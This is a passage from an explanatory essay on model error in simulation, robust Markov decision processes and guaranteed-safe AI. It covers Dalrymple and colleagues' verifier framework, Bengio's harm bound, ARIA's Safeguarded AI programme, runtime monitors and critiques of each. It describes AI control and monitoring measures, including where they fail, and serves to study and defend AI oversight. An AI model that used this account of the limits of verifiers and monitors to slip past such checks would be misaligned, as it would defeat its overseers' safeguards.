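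Nabergall and colleagues agree that structure sometimes matters a great deal. About seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the European weather model predicted that it would hit New York, while the American model predicted that it would go out to sea. A model that lacked the chemical reactions on polar clouds that cause the Antarctic ozone hole could not have predicted the hole from any starting weather. But modellers report that most small changes in structure have small effects, so Nabergall and colleagues want people to judge each model on its own evidence. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail and maintain that structural error limits the forecasts of any structurally unstable model in principle.

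The fish pond example shows that averaging over perturbed states can produce high confidence in a wrong prediction, though the reply gives good reasons to doubt that this usually happens. The point about closeness also applies to Soto's physicists. If they check their simulator against experiments that last days or years, they are measuring something like one-step error, and the simulator could pass every such test and still go wrong over a billion years.

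Errors in a model may affect long-run statistics less than forecasts for a particular week. By weeks 16 and 32, the two sets of fish forecasts had become similar again, because both had spread into the same long-run pattern. Someone who only needed the average number of fish over a century could probably use the wrong law. Frigg and colleagues warn that this doesn't always happen, and for Mercury, a missing term changes the long-run statistics too.

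The physicists could reduce the danger by perturbing the laws as well as the states. They could add a random error at every step, as large as the model's known one-step error. For the fish, this would turn a confident wrong forecast for week eight into a vague one. They could also score each design under several rival laws. For instance, they could test a diamond press design at each of the transition pressures that Pickard and colleagues calculated with different density functionals. The design with the best average score would then probably be a press that can measure what it has made and adjust its pressure.

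Varying the laws of physics between simulated worlds would also reward designs that can discover new physics, since a machine that does experiments before it builds anything would have an advantage. This ability gains a design nothing if every world has the same physics.

The physicists would still have to decide how much weight to give each law, and the share of simulated worlds in which a design succeeds is not its chance of success in the real one. *Escape from model land* argues that decisions are more robust when based on people's best estimate of the real quantity than on the optimum of an imperfect simulation. If a design succeeds in 99% of the simulated worlds, but the physicists see a one in five chance that all their candidate laws are missing something important, they should be much less than 99% confident in it.

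## Guarantees that must hold for every plausible model

A design that does very well in 99 simulated worlds and destroys the factory in the hundredth can still have the best average score. Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear power plants want a plan to be acceptable in every world that might be the real one. With this stricter requirement, they don't have to decide how much weight to give each world, but they have a greater need for extra accuracy.

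### The best worst case

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of a step-by-step decision problem. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) warned that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities, and that estimates of them are often far from accurate. They and Iyengar (2005) therefore replaced the single estimate with a set of possible values.

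In a robust MDP, the planner looks for the policy π with the highest worst-case return:

guaranteed score = max over π of [min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)]

Here 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, every version of the transition probabilities the planner considers plausible, and R(π, P) is the average total reward of policy π if P is the true version. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compares this to a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an adversary then picks the worst P in the set. One simple set allows each probability to differ from its estimate by at most ε, with a smaller ε for transitions that appear more often in the data.

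Suppose a machine with two speeds makes diamond every day until it breaks down for good. At the slow speed it makes 1 tonne a day, and engineers know from long experience that it has a 5% chance of breaking down at the end of each day. It lasts 20 days on average, so it makes an average of 20 tonnes. At the fast speed it makes 3 tonnes a day. The best estimate of its daily chance of breaking down is 10%, which would mean an average of 30 tonnes, but the engineers are unsure of the 10% estimate.

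| Plausible chance of breakdown at the fast speed | Worst-case output at the fast speed | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2–18% | 16.7 tonnes | 20 tonnes (slow) |
| 4–16% | 18.8 tonnes | 20 tonnes (slow) |
| 7–13% | 23.1 tonnes | 23.1 tonnes (fast) |
| 9–11% | 27.3 tonnes | 27.3 tonnes (fast) |
| exactly 10% | 30 tonnes | 30 tonnes (fast) |

Narrowing the set of plausible models never rules out a plan that was acceptable in all of them, because every remaining model was in the original set. It can also make new plans acceptable. For example, an owner who needs at least 20 tonnes can use the fast speed once the engineers have shown that the chance of breakdown is at most 15%.

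Reducing uncertainty also keeps raising the guarantee after the plan has stopped changing. If the chance of breakdown could be as high as 10% plus ε, the worst-case output is 3/(0.10 + ε) tonnes, or about 30 − 300ε when ε is small. Each percentage point of uncertainty therefore lowers the guarantee by about 3 tonnes. Halving a small error removes half of the loss here, compared with three quarters under the squared law for smooth problems.

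Guaranteeing the last few tonnes takes much more test data, though. With 95% confidence, the engineers need about 400 days of data to narrow the range to 3 percentage points either side, and about 3,600 to narrow it to 1 point. If the true chance is 10%, the machine makes 30 tonnes in all of the last three rows, so the extra 3,200 days only increase the amount the owner can guarantee. A higher guarantee could matter a lot to a safety regulator but not at all to an owner who just wants diamond.

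A worst-case planner can guarantee better results by learning as it goes. Suppose a factory has ten batches of carbon and two processes, exactly one of which works. A planner that always uses the first process guarantees no successes. If it tosses a coin to choose the process for each batch, it guarantees five successes on average. If it tosses a coin only for the first batch and switches processes if that batch fails, it guarantees an average of 9.5. Grand-Clément uses a problem like this to show that the best policy may have to depend on what has happened so far.

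Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst case in a set of models of arbitrary shape can be NP-hard even for one fixed policy, so no known method is fast in every case. Iyengar proved that the standard planning methods still work if the set is "rectangular", meaning that the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. But making a set rectangular can add models that nobody believes. In the factory with two processes, the adversary could then make both fail, and the guarantee would fall to zero. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that separate choices for different states can also make plans highly conservative.

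### Covering the truth

If the real world is in the set, then for every plan

worst-case score ≤ true score

because the true model is one of those the adversary could have chosen. This holds for all plans at once, so even a search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plans can't find one whose guaranteed score is too high. The optimizer's curse doesn't arise. If the real world is outside the set, this protection disappears, and a wide search will favour plans that every model in the set overrates.

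A set of plausible models can therefore be very imprecise and still be safe to use. Suppose the true chance of breakdown at the fast speed is 17%. Engineers who put it between 2% and 18% will run the machine slowly and get 20 tonnes. If they instead put it between 9% and 11%, they will run the machine fast and get 17.6 tonnes after promising 27.3.

Only the upper end of the range affects the choice, so an engineer who assumed an 18% chance of breakdown would do the same as one who considered the whole range from 2% to 18%. Such a model is conservative, meaning that its errors are all on the safe side, but it also rejects some good plans. If the true chance were 10%, the conservative engineer would give up 10 tonnes.

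Whether a model's error is on the safe side depends on the objective, so a general-purpose simulator can't err on the safe side for everyone. For example, a simulator that leaves out air resistance makes a thrown ball land too far away, at least in still air and without spin. That error is safe for someone who has to keep the ball out of a garden beyond the barn, but not for someone who has to reach the barn, because the real ball may fall short.

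### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide guarantees of this kind. The approach has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier either proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

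The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the model to be complete or its predictions to be precise. But it should represent both ordinary, or Bayesian, uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, which is named after the economist Frank Knight. In the machine example, a 10% chance of breakdown is Bayesian uncertainty. The uncertainty is Knightian if we don't know whether that chance is 7% or 13% and have no probabilities for the two values.

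They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- Level 0 has no explicit model.
- Level 1 is a learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned source of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking whether it takes established scientific models seriously enough.
- Level 3 consists of cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited.
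- Level 4 comes with a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics.
- Level 5 needs no model, because the system meets the specification in every possible world.

The ranking depends on how thoroughly people can check a model, so a learned simulator like LeWorldModel would stay at level 1 however small its prediction error became.

At level 4, a sound abstraction is a coarse model that allows everything the detailed physics allows. For example, a model of a room might specify only that the air stays between 15 and 25 degrees. It is sound if no possible movement of the molecules takes the air outside that range. Soto's coarse simulator would need to be sound before anyone could use it to give a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that producing and verifying such models will take immense computation.

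They also address the problem of undiscovered physics. Present theories seem completely accurate in some domains, so the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This would prevent a search from choosing a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong about untested conditions.

Dalrymple had earlier sketched a more ambitious plan to use AI to help people write a formal model of much of science, from quantum chemistry upwards. He expected this to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Some of the uncertainty sets in such a model would have to be very wide. For example, a plan for a diamond press would be very restrictive if it had to work at every transition pressure that different density functionals give. Measurements narrow this range for diamond, but they don't exist for a material that nobody has made.

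When a model might be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues would weaken the guarantee. If a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each one, the plan should meet its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. A demanding guarantee for a long plan therefore still requires a very reliable model. To guarantee 99% over ten years of daily steps, ε would have to be below about three in a million.

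### Bounding harm across theories

A planner needs a principled way to choose which models to include in its set. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues offer one in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their machine starts with a list of theories about the world and a prior probability for each, then updates the probabilities with each observation. Before an agent acts, the machine calculates how likely harm would be under each theory.

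An unlucky run of observations can lower the true theory's probability, but is unlikely to lower it by a large factor. Let P(i*) be the true theory's prior probability and δ a small number that the designer chooses. The chance that the theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ·P(i*) is at most δ. For example, if the prior is 10% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below 0.5%.

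The machine can keep every theory that has a probability of at least 0.5% and block any action that would be too dangerous if any one of them were true. As long as the true theory is among those it keeps, the real chance of harm from an action can't be higher than the highest chance under any of them. As observations accumulate, false theories that predict badly will fall below 0.5%, and the machine can permit more actions.

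Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that uses each theory's current probability. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

true chance of harm ≤ max over i of [P(i | data) × hᵢ] / (δ·P(i*))

Here hᵢ is the chance of harm under theory i. The bound follows from the earlier result. The true theory's product, P(i* | data) × h, can't exceed the largest product on the list, and P(i* | data) is at least δ·P(i*). So h is at most the largest product divided by δ·P(i*).

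If the largest product is one in a million, then with the same prior and δ as before, the chance of harm is at most 1 in 5,000. But if the true theory had a prior of only one in a million, the limit would be 20, which is useless because no probability is above 1.

The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so has to guess how low the true theory's prior probability might be. Guessing lower is safer, but it keeps more false theories on the list and blocks more actions. The proof also assumes that the true theory is on the list. If every theory on the list has the same structural error, the bound may not hold, however much data the machine collects.

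### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could run physical systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees.

The programme has since moved its effort to a broader set of tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a team to train specialised ones. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

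ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that Nora Ammann has taken over as director and that Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. ARIA has cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to completion. It is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

The move to cybersecurity avoids some of the hardest questions about fidelity, because a verifier can read a program's code in full, whereas nobody can write down everything that affects a power grid. But a proof about software still relies on assumptions about the hardware and about what attackers can do. According to ARIA, the 2026 call for proposals included a separate track for a team that would attack the verified systems. ARIA's stated reasons for the change of direction were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change isn't evidence that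 accurate models of physical systems are impossible. However, the programme will now test such models less than it once planned to.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that ARIA revised in May 2026, Ammann still has large ambitions for world models. She wants a common mathematical language for systems that change in steps or continuously, with or without randomness, and with both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists among the theory teams' goals a way to "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system, which is the conservative modelling that Dalrymple and colleagues described.

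Ammann expects less from verification for climate, epidemics and economies, where scientists are unsure what causes what. Verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct. That could expose hidden contradictions, but it wouldn't guarantee the model's forecasts, because a consistent model can still be wrong.

### People, starting conditions and unknown failures

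In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee argues against the idea that an AI could become far more capable than people by practising in a simulated world. He doubts that more detailed physics in the simulation would solve the main problems. His objections apply equally to guarantees that rest on a simulation.

One objection is that human behaviour is hard to simulate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee credits the simulator's quality to the real driving data behind it. But to accurately simulate a police officer directing traffic, Waymo would have to simulate the officer's brain as well as the body, which no present computer can do.

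Dalrymple and colleagues would model each person as a set of possible behaviours instead of simulating the brain, and the verifier would check the plan against every behaviour in the set. For example, the set for a pedestrian could include movement in any direction at up to 5 metres per second. A pedestrian standing 2 metres from the traffic could then be in front of a car in less than half a second, so a car with a strict guarantee would have to drive very slowly past everyone on the pavement. A narrower set would let it drive normally, but the engineers would need evidence about how people behave to justify it.

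Lee also objects that a planner often doesn't know the starting conditions. He imagines China using an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The AI would need to know where the Taiwanese troops are, what secret weapons Taiwan's allies have, how good morale is and whether the American public would support intervention. It can't deduce these facts from physics, and China can't stage practice invasions to collect data. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

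A planner can put unknown starting conditions into the uncertainty set, but the worst case may then be so bad that no plan passes. That result is useful if doing nothing is safe, but it is little help to a company or government that has to act anyway. To narrow the set, people have to collect facts. One of ARIA's teams, for instance, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry for its work on models of drug supply chains.

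The hardest objection to answer is about failures that nobody has thought of. Engineers can't simulate a rocket atom by atom, so they have to decide what to leave out, and Lee points out that this requires knowing how rockets fail. A team that doesn't know that fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course may leave sloshing out of the simulator. Widening the range of every known quantity wouldn't help, because sloshing would still be missing from every model in the set.

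Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification can be no more reliable than the model it rests on. A proof that a diamond press never overheats applies only to the press in the model. If the real press has a faulty valve that the model leaves out, it can overheat even if the proof is flawless. Ammann accepts much of this. She writes that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

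Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees will be strong enough to use. They also argue that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing because an agent can succeed with a rough model if it watches what happens and corrects its mistakes, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm before the agent acts.

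A stronger reply is that a guarantee only requires the model to be right, or to err on the safe side, about the effects that the specification covers. Engineers already prove properties of aircraft controllers with models that leave out most of the world, because they know or can control the conditions in which the controllers operate.

Ammann would add a monitor that compares new observations with the model while the system is running. If they stopped matching, a simpler backup controller could take over. This would catch some failures missing from the model, provided they showed up in the observations early enough. An operator might have hours to respond to an unexpected drift in a chemical plant, but a rocket can break up within seconds of the first abnormal reading.
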